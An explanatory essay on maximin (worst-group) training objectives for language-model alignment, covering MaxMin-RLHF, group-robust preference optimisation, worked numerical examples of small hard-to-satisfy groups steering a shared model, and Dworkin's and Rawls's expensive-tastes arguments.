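# Expensive Tastes and Extreme Groups in Maximin AI Alignment

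## What is a worst-group objective, and why would anyone use one?

A worst-group objective is a training goal that scores an AI model by how well it satisfies the group it serves worst. Suppose a chatbot's answers satisfy teachers at 0.9 and nurses at 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chatbot's score is 0.3, and only an improvement for nurses raises it. Economists and philosophers call this rule maximin, because it maximises the minimum score. Researchers applied it to training large language models in 2024, to protect minorities whose preferences disappear when developers train on average preferences.

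A group may score low because the model neglects it or because no answer would please it much. A worst-group objective optimizes the whole model for the lowest-scoring group even in the second case.

### Training on preferences

Most chatbots begin as a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers then shape its answers by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes in three steps. First, the developers train the model on good examples of the task to produce a reference model. Next, the reference model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, human annotators mark the answer they prefer in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. Finally, the developers train the language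 model to write answers that receive a high reward.

The fitting relies on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It makes the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depend on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

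In the last step the developers do not maximise reward alone. A reward model is only an estimate, and it can give high marks to peculiar text that no annotator ever judged. So the developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model. They look for the policy π (the technical word for a model's probability of giving each answer to each prompt) that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts x and answers y, and π₀ is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of a departure. The best policy under this formula takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

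None of these steps records which annotators preferred which answer. Suppose that 95 of every 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the other five prefer B. The single reward model that best fits all their choices scores A higher than B by ln(95/5), or about 2.9. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A 19 times as often as B when β is 1, and 361 times as often when β is 0.5, even to the five who prefer B.

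Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version, in which a single reward model converges on the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The gap between the resulting model and a given group's best model has a lower bound, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, which is a strong name for it. Any single model that answers opposed groups alike, including one trained by maximin, will leave some of them short of their own best model.

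Their measurements show the effect on small groups. They had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators, one that wanted answers an elementary-school pupil could follow and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. With equal numbers from each group, the single reward model predicted the first group's choices with an accuracy of 0.668 and the second's with 0.704. As they reduced the share of PhD-level annotators, accuracy on that minority fell to 0.488 at a ratio of 2:1, 0.452 at 6:1 and 0.42 at 10:1, all worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Accuracy on the majority stayed between 0.716 and 0.728.

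Those annotators were simulated, but Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used real people's ratings of coffee rather than text. They derived one pairwise choice from each of 3,369 respondents' ratings of four coffees. They then measured how far each of six overlapping groups fell short of its own best mix of coffees, as a ratio where 1 is perfect and higher is worse. Training one mix on everyone's pooled preferences raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.28, against 1.12 for an untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often.

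Two other papers make similar arguments. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that treating annotators' average preferences as an adequate substitute for users' varied preferences can sideline underrepresented groups. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers developers who can collect only a limited amount of feedback. Maximising mean utility can leave some subgroups below their minimum acceptable level even when the budget is large enough to meet everyone's minimum. The best reason to try another objective is that this neglect is avoidable.

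### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues replace the single reward with one reward per group, and the average with a minimum:

max over π of min over u of { E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

Here u runs over the groups, and rᵤ is the group reward, a learned score of how much group u likes an answer. The rule comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Under the egalitarian principle in that field, a society should maximise the lowest utility among its members. The groups still share a single policy, meaning that one model gives them all the same distribution of answers.

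1. Collect preference choices, with a record of which annotator made each one, and decide how many groups to look for.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose current reward model best predicts that annotator's choices.
3. Refit each group's reward model on the annotators now in the group. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Compute the average group reward that the current policy earns from each group.
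5. Pick the group with the lowest average.
6. Update the policy towards that group's reward, less the penalty for leaving the reference model.
7. Go back to step 4, since a different group may now be the lowest.

The groups are whatever clusters people's choices fall into, so nobody has to declare which group they belong to. Step 5 compares the scores of separately fitted reward models, which makes sense only if a score of 0.4 means the same thing for each group.

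The first experiment used GPT-2, a small 2019 model, and IMDb film reviews. Four fifths of the preference data favoured positive sentiment and one fifth favoured brevity. Ordinary RLHF with a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This is fair evidence that MaxMin-RLHF can recover a lost minority preference, but a review can easily be both, so the majority had to give up almost nothing. The experiment did not test what happens when pleasing one group means displeasing another.

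The larger experiments used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of wishes that look more opposed. GPT-4 again simulated the annotators, with 30 per group for training and 10 for testing. The clustering procedure put every annotator in the right group by its fourth round. GPT-4 also judged each trained model's answers to 50 prompts against those of the untrained Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, with the majority's figure first and the minority's second.

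| Wishes (majority / minority) | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, data 1:1 | Single reward, data 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary-school level / PhD level | 57.50 / 60.00 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 55.11 / 45.08 |
| Concise / very informative | 54.50 / 56.00 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 53.96 / 45.98 |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.78 / 55.56 | 55.85 / 52.62 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

On every pair, the minority scores at least ten points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward trained at 10:1, and the majority does no worse. But this comparison favors MaxMin-RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users for the clustering as evenly split between the two groups, so the method seems to have learned from balanced data while the 10:1 baseline did not. Compared with the single reward trained at 1:1, the minority gains only two to eight points, and with 50 prompts, one answer changes the score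 by about two points.

Oddly, the model also beat its predecessor both with people who want friendly answers and with people who want unfriendly ones. If the two groups had simply reversed each other's verdicts, the win rates on that pair would add up to 100, but they add up to 113. Some of the improvement must have been in qualities that both simulated groups liked, unless it was noise. Either way, these experiments, like the GPT-2 one, provide little evidence about a group that can be pleased only by making others worse off.

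Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) later found a different weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which their paper *SharedRep-RLHF* calls the "de-facto framework" for fairness between groups with diverse preferences. They reran the film-review test with smaller and smaller minorities, and the minority needed a share of about 20 per cent to come near parity with the majority. In a variant in which the minority wanted positive and concise reviews, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.673 at a 20 per cent share to 0.590 at 1 per cent. A policy trained on the true rewards reached 0.808. The cause is step 3, in which each reward model learns only from its own group's choices, and a small group supplies few.

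Their remedy lets the groups' reward models share a layer that learns from everybody's data. At a minority share of 1 per cent, it raised the minority's score to 0.687. On school mathematics problems, with a minority that liked long Socratic explanations, it helped at shares of up to 10 per cent but did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15 and 20 per cent. The finding is a concern for the maximin rule because a very small group can have the lowest reward, and so steer the training, while the estimate of what it wants is the least reliable.

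### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a worst-group rule without a reward model. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimization, a better-known but unrelated algorithm.) They build on direct preference optimisation, which uses the fact that the best policy and the reward determine each other. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on annotators' choices, with a loss that is high when the model favours the rejected answers more than the reference model does.

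The group robust version computes this loss for each group separately and minimises the largest. To do this, it gives each group a weight. At each step the algorithm draws an example from some group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the example's loss, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups that have accumulated high losses therefore have more influence on the model. A correction for group size compensates for the algorithm drawing small groups less often.

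Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method lets the policy see which group is asking, by adding a group label to the prompt. In Ramesh and colleagues' main experiment, the prompt opens "Opinion of people in" a named country, so the model can answer one way for Nigeria and another for Japan. This difference matters a great deal for the objection. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the label is visible and the policy can take any form, then the policy that solves the ordinary problem, by giving each group its own best distribution of answers, also solves the worst-group problem, so no group has to give way to another. The worst-group rule is then useful only for sharing out the limited capacity of a real model and making up for scarce data or hard-to-learn groups.

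The experiments are consistent with that interpretation. In simulations with two artificial groups and 300 preference pairs, the robust methods had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training when the groups differed in size, in the spread of their responses, or in both. Where only size differed, reweighting the data by group size did nearly as well. In some other simulations, one robust variant overfitted and chose worse actions than its ordinary counterpart.

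The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B, a small open model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The model had to prefer each country's most popular answer to another answer picked at random. Over five runs, the robust method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between best and worst. It did this by putting more weight on two countries that the model handled badly before preference training, a weakness that Ramesh and colleagues trace to the base model. But because the target was each country's most popular answer, the training data left out the preferences of people in the minority, as in ordinary RLHF.

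Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be overly conservative and reduce average performance, and they offer a blend of the worst-group and average objectives. Brodkey and colleagues go further in using group information. In their example, two equally common types of user each value a different one of two responses at 1 and the other at 0. Any single mix of the responses gives an average of one half, while a policy that can use the user's type gives everyone 1. Their method aims to do as well for every group at once as the best fixed mix for that group, which is a stronger goal than minimising the largest loss. In the coffee study it brought the worst group's ratio down to 1.08.

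A shared policy is still the relevant case when the system does not know who is asking, or when its makers want one standard of behaviour for everyone. In those cases, the interests of different groups can conflict.

### A running example

A small invented example shows the conflict. A chatbot serves two groups, M with 95 per cent of users and H with 5 per cent, and cannot tell which group a user belongs to. It can respond to a prompt with A every time, B every time, or a mix of the two. Both groups' rewards are on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the penalty for departing from the reference model is left out.

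| Policy | Group M (95%) | Group H (5%) | Average over users | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Half A, half B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Always B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training on average reward favors A, which scores 0.86 to B's 0.20. The maximin objective favors B, even if the chatbot can mix the two. If it gives A with probability p, group M gets 0.2 + 0.7p and group H gets 0.2 − 0.1p. Group H's reward is the lower of the two whenever p is above zero, and it falls as p rises, so the minimum is highest at p = 0, where the chatbot always gives B. Compared with A, B lowers group M's reward by 0.7 and raises group H's by 0.1.

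Group size doesn't affect this calculation, so the choice would still be B if H were one user in a million. H determines the choice because it is a hard-to-satisfy group, one whose reward stays low under every response the model could give. If the chatbot could see who was asking, it would give A to M and B to H, for rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, and the conflict would disappear.

### The objection

Few people looking at the table would want a chatbot that serves B to everyone. The objection to worst-group objectives is that they favor this chatbot, and that they give groups control of a shared model for reasons that may have nothing to do with neglect. The objection takes four forms, depending on why H's numbers are low.

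H's preferences may be hard to satisfy. Its members might want every answer to include a full derivation and a source for each claim, which would make the chatbot tiresome for everyone else and H only a little happier. An expensive taste is a preference whose holder needs more resources than usual to reach an ordinary level of welfare. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made such tastes a standard argument against equalising welfare.

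Or H may just be unusual. The simulated users who wanted unfriendly replies were not asking for anything harder to write. Satisfying them would make replies worse for most other users, because few people share their preference and a shared policy cannot be rude to some users and civil to the rest.

More troublingly, H may want something harmful. Its members may score A low because A does not demean a third group of people, and B slightly higher because B does so mildly. The maximin objective would then make the chatbot a little more demeaning for all its users because the 5 per cent in H prefer it.

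Finally, a group may understate its rewards. Suppose H's true rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, but its members make both look 0.7 lower. With the true figures, the maximin policy would give A seven times in eight, and both groups would average about 0.81. With the false figures, it would give B every time, raising H's true reward to 0.9 and lowering M's to 0.2.

The table and the policy that maximin selects are the same in all four cases. Both would also be the same if H were speakers of a language that the chatbot writes badly, who score every answer low because the answers are poor. Worst-group objectives are meant to address exactly this kind of complaint.

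## How does the hardest group to satisfy come to control the model?

Although the maximin objective has no setting for how much each group counts, it can always be written as a weighted average over the groups. Writing it this way shows that H's control over the chatbot in the running example isn't an accident of the numbers, how much weight H has, and why H's share of the users doesn't affect that weight.

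### The weights inside a minimum

Fix a policy, and imagine an opponent who may divide a total weight of 1 among the groups and wants the weighted average reward to be as low as possible. If the chatbot always answers A, an even split between M and H gives an average of 0.5. The opponent does better by putting everything on H, which gives 0.1. No division goes lower, because an average can't fall below its smallest member. So for any policy

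min over u of E[rᵤ] = min over w of Σ wᵤ · E[rᵤ]

where w runs over all ways of dividing the weight. Maximising the minimum is therefore a game in which the developers choose a policy to raise the weighted average and the opponent chooses weights to lower it. Ramesh and colleagues set up their worst-group training as a zero-sum game of this kind.

The minimax theorem, a classical result in game theory, says that the order of play doesn't matter as long as the policy can be any mix of responses:

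max over π of min over w of Σ wᵤ · E[rᵤ] = min over w of max over π of Σ wᵤ · E[rᵤ]

On the right-hand side, the opponent chooses the weights first, and the developers then train on an ordinary weighted average. A maximin model is therefore also a best model for one particular weighted average, whose weights, the group weights, are the worst that anyone could have picked. The argument still holds with the penalty for leaving the reference model, since that penalty is the same for every group. The equivalence is only a guide for real neural networks, but Ramesh and colleagues prove that the game has a balance point in the simpler case where training changes only the model's last layer.

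These formulas leave out population shares, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. The possible weights cover every mixture of the groups, so a worst-group model protects against any mixture of users, including one made up entirely of H. Developers who don't know who will use their chatbot might want that protection, but those in the running example know that 95 per cent of users are in M.

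### The price of B

If H has weight w and M has weight 1 − w, always answering A scores 0.9 − 0.8w. Always answering B scores 0.2 whatever the weights, because both groups rate B at 0.2. A scores higher when w is below 0.875, the two tie at 0.875, and B scores higher above that.

An average over users gives H a weight of 0.05. For a weighted average to select B, the developers would have to raise that weight to at least 0.875, which means counting each member of H as much as 133 members of M. Among 100 users, switching from A to B makes 95 people lose 0.7 each, or 66.5 in total, and five people gain 0.1 each, or 0.5 in total. Each member of M loses 7 times as much as each member of H gains, and M's total loss is 133 times H's total gain. If H were one user in a million, M's total loss would be about 7 million times H's gain.

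Many people think gains to the worse off should count for more, but they can think so without accepting this rate. Developers who counted a gain to a member of H a hundred times as much as the same gain to anyone else would give H a weight of 0.84 and still choose A.

The penalty for leaving the reference model softens the result. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. H has the lower reward at every mix that includes any A, so H holds all the weight in training. But H prefers B by only 0.1, so the trained model still gives A 27 per cent of the time, and M's expected reward is 0.39. With the same β, training on the average reward gives A 99.9 per cent of the time and M a reward of 0.90. When β is 0.02, the maximin model gives A less than 1 per cent of the time. A large penalty therefore limits how far a nearly indifferent group can move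 the model, though it also keeps everyone else from getting A.

### When one group has all the weight

At the maximin solution, any group whose reward is above the minimum has a weight of zero, because the opponent could otherwise lower the average by moving weight off it. Only the groups tied for the lowest reward carry weight, and economists call them binding.

In the running example, answering B leaves M and H tied at 0.2, and any weight on H from 0.875 to 1 is consistent with that policy. A small change to M's score for B would leave only one possible weight. If M rated B at 0.3, M would never be the worst-off group, so H would hold all the weight. If M rated B at 0.1, always answering B would make M the worst-off group. The best policy would then answer A one time in nine, leaving both groups at 0.189, with a weight of 0.889 on H and 0.111 on M.

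When two groups want opposite answers and tie, their weights must give both answers the same weighted average, since otherwise the developers could raise the average by favouring one answer. H's weight times H's preference gap (0.1) therefore equals M's weight times M's gap (0.8). The weights are inversely proportional to the gaps, so the group that cares less about the answer gets more influence over it.

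MaxMin-RLHF trains on only the lowest-reward group at each update, so its weighting of groups is less smooth. When two groups are nearly tied, the lowest position switches between them, and each group's share of the updates acts as its weight.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in an appendix to *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. Their method uses the swapped order of play to avoid retraining a model repeatedly. It first computes the best weights from samples of the reference model's answers, then trains once on the weighted reward. Applying this to MaxMin-RLHF, they state that the optimal weights always fall on a single group, which a developer could find by computing one number per group. If that were right, every worst-group objective would amount to training for one group alone.

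Two groups with opposite tastes provide a counterexample. Suppose the reference model gives answers X and Y equally often, one group rates X at 1 and Y at −1, the other does the reverse, and β is 1. With a weight of one half on each group, the combined reward is zero for both answers, so the best policy is the reference model itself. Both groups average zero, and the penalty is zero. With all the weight on the first group, the model gives X 88 per cent of the time. The first group then averages 0.76 and the second −0.76, which the penalty lowers to −1.09. Maximin maximizes the lowest score, and 0 is higher than −1.09, so the right weights are one half each. The same holds for any pair of groups with exactly opposite rewards that average zero under the reference model on every prompt.

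The mistake comes from confusing two orders of play. If the policy is fixed, the opponent can do no better than to put all its weight on one group. If the opponent must commit first and the policy responds, the quantity to minimise is a convex function of the weights, and its minimum often spreads the weight across groups. Huang and colleagues prove this convexity themselves for their safety problem.

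The error is in a side remark about an idea that Huang and colleagues leave to future work, and it doesn't affect their main results. Searching over all the weightings, not just those that put all the weight on one group, fixes the method and would let developers see how much influence each group will have before training. In Huang and colleagues' tests, which had one safety constraint instead of several groups, the computed weight settled after about 600 prompts but tended to be too high when they sampled fewer than 100 responses per prompt.

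### Who is worst off?

The running example assumes that both groups' rewards are on the same scale from 0 to 1, which pairwise choices can't establish. Only the gap between two rewards matters in the Bradley–Terry model, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Huang and colleagues note that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt.

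Adding a constant to the reward is harmless when training on a single reward, because it raises every answer's score equally and the best policy stays the same. A worst-group objective compares reward levels across groups, so the constant matters. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to H's scores but not to M's.

| Added to H's scores | H's scores for A and B | How often H picks B over A | Maximin share of A | M's reward |
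|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 52.5% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 and 0.45 | 52.5% | 31% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.70 | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 and 1.00 | 52.5% | 100% | 0.90 |

Every row fits H's choices equally well. From the first row to the last, the maximin chatbot goes from never answering A to always answering A, and any mix in between is the maximin solution for some constant. More annotators wouldn't help, since they would only measure the 52.5 per cent more precisely.

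If the developers do nothing, incidental features of training, such as the reward network's starting values, set the level of each group's rewards. They can instead choose a convention, such as setting each group's average reward under the reference model to zero. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, M's scores become 0.35 for A and −0.35 for B, and H's become −0.05 for A and 0.05 for B. The maximin policy is then to answer A half the time, as the reference model does, because any move towards A puts H below zero and any move towards B puts M below zero. Under this convention, when two groups rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, either group can block any departure from the reference model, however small the group and however mild its preference.

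This partly supports the objection, because a group whose low score is an artefact of the fitting can take control of a model without being badly served. But it also makes the objection harder to test, since "hard to satisfy" is defined by a level of reward, which nobody can identify from comparisons alone. Developers could ask people for ratings on a scale with fixed end points, say from useless to perfect, but that assumes one group's "perfect" matches another's.

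The size of the gaps between rewards is also ambiguous, because a fitted gap is the product of strength of feeling and consistency of choice. Suppose one person values an answer 0.2 above the alternative and chooses fairly consistently, while another values it 0.8 above and chooses erratically. Both might pick it 73 per cent of the time, which would give both a fitted gap of 1. In the extreme case that Brodkey and colleagues describe, people always pick the answer they like better, so their choices reveal the order of their preferences but not the intensity.

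In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this can reduce average utility. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy that a method learns. Assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices are equally sensitive to a difference in utility, they show that the lowest possible distortion is about half that sensitivity. The full formula, given by Brodkey and colleagues, comes to 1.08 when the sensitivity is 1 and to 5 when it is 10. When people choose as consistently as in the second case, no method can guarantee more than a fifth of the best average utility.

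Their results concern averages. Taking a minimum over groups requires the same missing information, and also requires knowing how consistently each group's members choose, since this may differ between groups. When two groups with opposite wishes tie, the one with the smaller fitted gap has the larger weight. In the variant where M rates B at 0.1, halving H's gap raises H's weight from 0.889 to 0.941. The gap could halve because H's members care less or because they filled in the survey carelessly.

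### Losses that cannot fall

Ramesh and colleagues' method avoids the problem of levels by comparing groups on a loss that depends only on differences between answers. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so it is near zero for confident correct predictions and large for confident wrong ones. But the lowest achievable loss differs from group to group.

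Imagine an erratic group that splits 60/40 on every comparison and a steady group that splits 95/5. The best prediction for the erratic group is 60 per cent, and its average loss is then

−0.6 · ln 0.6 − 0.4 · ln 0.4 = 0.673

The best possible loss for the steady group is 0.199. A model that predicts both groups as well as possible still has a worst-group loss of 0.673, and the worst group is always the erratic one. A model with no information about either group that always predicted 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.693, which is only slightly higher.

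Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses. Over a thousand steps of size 0.01, the erratic group's weight therefore grows to about 115 times the steady group's, even if the model already fits both groups perfectly. The steady group's loss would reach the erratic group's 0.673 only if the model predicted the steady group's 95/5 choices as 51/49. By then the model would have lost almost everything it had learned about that group's preferences.

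If the prompt carries a group label, the useless weight on the erratic group does little harm to the steady group, because a large enough model can fit both. Without a label, the model must make the same prediction for both groups. Suppose the erratic group chooses X over Y 60 per cent of the time and the steady group chooses Y 95 per cent of the time. If the groups are equally large, training on the average loss gives a predicted share for X of 32.5 per cent, with losses of 0.83 for the erratic group and 0.43 for the steady one. Training on the worst group's loss gives 50 per cent, whatever the sizes of the groups, and a loss of 0.693 for both. The model then gives X and Y equal probability, even though the steady group almost always chooses Y.

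Statisticians know this problem from older kinds of prediction. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, warn that worst-group training may end up fitting one dominant group and ignoring the others. They show that in linear regression, a group's error is the distance between the model and the group's own best model plus the variance of the noise in the group's data. Training can reduce only the distance.

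Suppose a model has to learn a single slope, the true slope is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and the input has a variance of 1. If neither group's data are noisy, minimising the worse of the two groups' errors gives a slope of 0.5. If only the noise in the first group's data increases, the slope falls to 0.25 at a noise variance of 0.5 and to 0 at a noise variance of 1. At that point the model is the same as if it had been trained on the first group alone, so the second group gains nothing from being in the data.

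A group's lowest achievable loss can also be high because its members supply less information. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers groups that record different sets of tests, and holds that absolute losses can be soundly compared only when the groups have equal achievable losses. The paper proves that if two groups describe the same population and one records extra tests, its lowest achievable loss is no higher than the other's. The group with fewer tests will tend to look neglected even when the model does as well as possible with its data. Chatbot users also supply different amounts of information, with some explaining what they want at length and others typing a few words.

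Both papers propose measuring each group by its regret, which is how far its outcome falls short of its own best outcome. A later section tests this fix on the running example.

### Evidence from trained networks

These arguments are algebraic, and the best-known experiments on worst-group training of neural networks point to memorisation instead as the cause of high losses. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that large networks could fit their training data perfectly, so every group's training loss fell towards zero and the worst-group rule had nothing left to correct. The networks still did badly on some groups in new data. Stronger regularisation, such as stopping training early to keep a network from memorising its examples, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and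 two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Those groups weren't impossible to predict, and the worst-group rule worked as its supporters hope when combined with stronger regularisation.

The result is compatible with the noise argument, though the two seem to conflict. A network that memorises all its training data also memorises annotators' inconsistent choices, so even an erratic group's training loss can fall to zero. Regularisation prevents this memorisation and so keeps the erratic group's loss above zero. Developers who follow Sagawa and colleagues' advice when training on noisy preference data should therefore expect that group to keep a high loss and a growing weight.

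No known study has measured a noisy group taking over a language model's training in this way, and no known experiment from 2025 or 2026 trains a shared language model by a worst-group rule when one group can be satisfied only at the others' expense. In Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment, each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted. Ramesh and colleagues' policy receives the group label as input. Brodkey and colleagues study opposed types, but their method also uses group membership, and they test it on people's ratings of coffees and on synthetic ratings of six answers to one question. For now, the claim that an incompatible group would dominate a deployed chatbot rests on the mathematics, which is not in doubt for the simple case. It is still unknown how often real groups resemble H and how closely an imperfectly trained model follows the objective.

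### Four reasons for a low reward

A group may score low because its tastes are rare, its preferences conflict with those of other groups, it has too little training data, or its labels are inconsistent. A worst-group objective gives the group more weight in every case, but the effect depends on the cause.

Conflict is the easiest to detect, because developers can train a model for the group alone and see whether its reward rises substantially. Suppose H rated A at 0.1 and B at 0.9, so that it was easy to please but wanted what M disliked. Maximin would choose A 47 per cent of the time and leave both groups at 0.53. M would lose 0.37 per person and H would gain 0.43. That would be a fair trade between two people, but with 95 people in M and five in H, M's total loss would be nearly 17 times H's total gain. The objection to maximin here is about the number of people affected. In the original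 example, H's own best model gives it only 0.2, and M loses a lot for a gain that H would hardly notice.

A group may prefer a form of answer that the reference model almost never produces and that no other group minds. Giving this group more weight then does little harm to the others, but it may not help the group much either. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer one time in a thousand and the group rates it 1 higher than the alternatives. A model trained on that group's reward alone gives the answer 0.27 per cent of the time when β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model, is 1, and 96 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. When β is 1, the group stays at the bottom and keeps its weight, while the model barely changes. A lower β or better examples would help this group more than further weight would.

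When a group has little data, its low score may be poor evidence of what the group wants. The earlier tests of MaxMin-RLHF with very small minorities showed that a reward model trained on few choices is a poor guide to the minority's preferences. Giving the group more weight then only trains the policy harder on a bad estimate. Ramesh and colleagues name both unbalanced data and groups that are harder to learn as sources of the disparities they want to remove. Collecting more comparisons from the group separates these causes. If its held-out loss keeps falling, the problem was too little data.

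Inconsistent labels are hard to distinguish from conflicting preferences. A group that splits 60/40 on a comparison may consist of people who each waver, or of six people in ten who always choose X and four who always choose Y, and the pooled choices are identical in both cases. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) criticises standard methods for treating conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one common truth, and using a single reward model for a group repeats this mistake within the group. Asking the same annotators the same question twice would distinguish the two cases. Waverers would change their answers, and their loss could never fall below 0.673. If the group contained two stable factions, their members would repeat their answers, and splitting the group in two could bring both losses close to zero. The split would also create a new minority with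 a claim to be the worst off, so developers who decide how many groups to look for also decide who can end up controlling the model.

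## What is Dworkin's expensive-tastes argument, and does it carry over to AI training?

In the 1970s, philosophers and economists debated whether a fair society owes extra money to someone who can't be content without costly things. Dworkin gave the best-known version of the expensive-tastes argument in 1981, as a reason not to define equality as equal satisfaction. Chatbot developers don't divide money among their users, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to them.

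### Income or satisfaction

Maximin is prominent in political philosophy because of John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) allows economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Clayton and Williams explain in *Some Questions for Egalitarians* that, on the usual reading, a society should first make its poorest group as wealthy as it can, then the next poorest, and so on up to the richest. Rawls identifies the least advantaged by comparing people's primary goods, not their levels of satisfaction. Primary goods are things that people want whatever their other aims, such as rights, opportunities and income.

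The economist Kenneth Arrow questioned this choice in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). He imagined two people with the same income, one content with plain food and the other desperately unhappy without plovers' eggs and old claret. By Rawls's measure they are equally well off, which seems to leave out something important about the second person's life.

Counting satisfaction instead creates a different problem. Suppose the two share 100 coins, and each coin buys the plain eater one point of satisfaction, while the epicure needs nine coins for a point. An equal split gives the plain eater 50 points and the epicure 5.6. A maximin rule over satisfaction gives the epicure 90 coins, so both have 10 points. The plain eater, who is in the same position as group M in the running example, loses 40 points, while the epicure gains 4.4.

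Rawls replied in a 1982 essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He compared a person who wants milk, bread and beans with one who wants expensive wines and exotic dishes. He argued that people help form their own preferences, so a society may fairly expect them to fit their tastes to their means. He objected that paying for expensive tastes would treat citizens as "passive carriers of desires". *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes the passage at length.

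Cohen agrees that the epicure example defeats equal satisfaction but finds Rawls's reason hard to reconcile with his other views. Rawls opposes extra reward for extra effort, because a person's willingness to try depends partly on good fortune and nobody can separate the two. Cohen asks why hard workers, who are partly responsible for their effort, should get no reward for it, while epicures, who are partly responsible for their tastes, should pay the full cost of them. In another statement of his position, Rawls avoids the question by not relying on choice. ArtsJournal's *Equality the arts and the problem of expensive tastes* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must take responsibility for their tastes "whether or not they have arisen from actual choices".

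T. M. Scanlon had offered a different kind of reason in his 1975 article "Preference and Urgency". A man might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His claim on strangers for help with the monument is still weaker than his claim for help getting enough to eat, even if both would cost them the same. On this view, the strength of a claim depends on how urgent the interest is, which other people can judge, and not on how strongly the man desires it.

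### Dworkin's case against equal welfare

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, starts with a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third hopes to enter politics, a fourth is a poet with humble needs, and a fifth is a sculptor who works in costly materials. The father can give them equal resources by leaving them equal sums, but to give them equal welfare he must leave the playboy more than the poet. Dworkin thinks most people would accept a larger share for the blind child, refuse one to the playboy, and place the politician and the sculptor somewhere between. Equality of welfare does not justify these distinctions, because each of the four needs more money than the poet to reach the same level of welfare.

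Dworkin argues against equality of welfare, and in this part of his essay he sets aside Rawls's question of whether inequality might help the worst-off. An egalitarian who values equality for its own sake must see something good in making the better-off worse off, even when nobody gains. Clayton and Williams describe this as the most influential objection to such views. Maximin avoids it because it never recommends making people worse off when nobody gains. But an equal-welfare rule and a maximin rule over welfare pick out the same person to help, so the epicure is a problem for both.

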